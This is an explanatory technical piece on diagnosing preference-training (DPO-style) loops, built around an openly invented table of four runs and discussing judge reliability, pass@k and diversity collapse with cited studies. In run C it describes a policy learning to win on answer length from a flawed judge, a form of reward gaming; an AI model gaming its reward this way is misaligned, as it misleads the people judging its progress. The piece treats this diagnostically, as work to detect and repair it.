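The following four runs are made up. Each trains a small model for four rounds on open-ended requests, and pass@k is measured on a separate set of problems with known answers. In all four runs, a fixed outside judge scores the samples on a five-point scale, and the gap between chosen and rejected samples falls from 1.80 to 0.20.

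| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen score, first and last round | 3.8, 4.5 | 3.8, 4.6 | 3.8, 3.7 | 3.8, 3.9 |
| Rejected score, first and last round | 2.0, 4.3 | 2.0, 4.4 | 2.0, 3.5 | 2.0, 3.7 |
| Training labels that agree on rescoring | 89% | 55% | 90% | 55% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 72% | 53% | 74% | 52% |
| Distinct meanings in 16 answers, start and now | 9, 8 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 | 9, 2 |
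| pass@1, start and now | 40%, 57% | 40%, 76% | 40%, 42% | 40%, 50% |
| pass@64, start and now | 78%, 80% | 78%, 79% | 78%, 77% | 78%, 61% |
| *Change in pass@1 after one trial round:* | | | | |
| Same settings | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same pairs, better judge | +3 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Rejected answers from the initial model | +2 | 0 | −1 | +3 |

Run A should continue. Its chosen answers are improving, the rejected ones have nearly caught up, and the labels are still reliable. Training with the real labels adds three points more than training with shuffled labels. Using old answers to widen the gap would gain slightly less than continuing as is.

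**Run B should stop training on these prompts.** Scores are high, and the model solves in one attempt almost everything it can solve in 64. Its answers still differ in meaning, so it hasn't collapsed, and neither a better judge nor older negatives helped. Harder prompts could justify a new run.

**In run C, the judge needs repair.** Label agreement and held-out accuracy look as good as in run A, but the outside scores have slipped. If the longer answer wins in 73% of the pairs, the policy has learned little besides length. The engineer should return to the best earlier checkpoint, relabel its pairs with the better judge, and check that length no longer predicts the labels.

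In run D, the model is more accurate than at the start, but its pass@64 has fallen 17 points and 16 answers now contain only two distinct meanings. A better judge can't help when the answers differ so little. Older negatives raise pass@1 but don't by themselves bring back other good answers. To restore variety, the engineer should go back to a checkpoint with a healthy pass@64, add varied good answers from earlier rounds to the chosen side, and keep the reference model closer to a fixed one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives theoretical support for that last step and for smaller updates.

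Continuing from the collapsed checkpoint in run D would be risky. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, neither 120 further training steps nor gradually removing the faulty reward restored a collapsed agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, explain that recovery is hard in reinforcement learning because the model stops sampling a valid solution once it becomes rare, and penalizing a wrong answer mostly moves probability to whatever is already common. Their method therefore also raises the probability of the reference model's top-ranked tokens, except the wrong one. On mathematics problems, it recovered 1.5% to 3.3% in pass@k, but its effect on a DPO loop is unknown.

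### Breaking the averages down by prompt

Runs A and B have the same average gap in the last round but very different label agreement. Suppose each response's score is the average of eleven gradings, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. If every pair in run A has a true gap of 0.2, two independent scorings agree on 89% of labels. If 90% of the pairs in run B have no gap and the other 10% have a gap of 2, the average is still 0.2, but agreement is only 55%. Further training in run B can still gain a lot from a few prompts, but nothing from the rest.

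Most real runs probably fit more than one reading. In the same round, a model can have mastered simple requests, lost variety in its stories, and had its medical answers scored by a poor judge. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) traces lost variety partly to overtraining on individual problems, and finds that most updates in a typical reinforcement learning run don't extend the range of problems the model can solve.

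*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, gives an example of how averages mislead. A 32-billion-parameter model attempted each of a set of hard mathematics problems eight times. On about 70% of training steps, every attempt failed and the loss was exactly zero. Verma had drafted the decision to end the run before noticing that the remaining steps had a healthy average reward of 0.48.

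Verma recommends logging the share of prompts on which all attempts get the same score, changing the reward if that share is high, and stopping training if scores still vary near a ceiling. But the share can also be high because the model has fully mastered the problems, so it helps to check how high the identical scores are. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does this and finds that almost all of them came from answers that met every criterion, and hardly any from answers that failed them all. Even this may not show mastery, because the criteria may have been too easy.

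A preference loop can sort its prompts in the same way. It can keep training on prompts with small but repeatable gaps, drop those whose answers all score high and differ in meaning, and use older or more varied samples for those that keep producing a single answer. If a prompt's answers differ but two good judges disagree about them, the prompt should get better labels or be left unlabeled. No study here has tested this sorting as a whole, and small samples make it unreliable for any one prompt. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will get all eight attempts right in 17% of rounds, so a prompt should show the same pattern in several rounds before the loop drops it.
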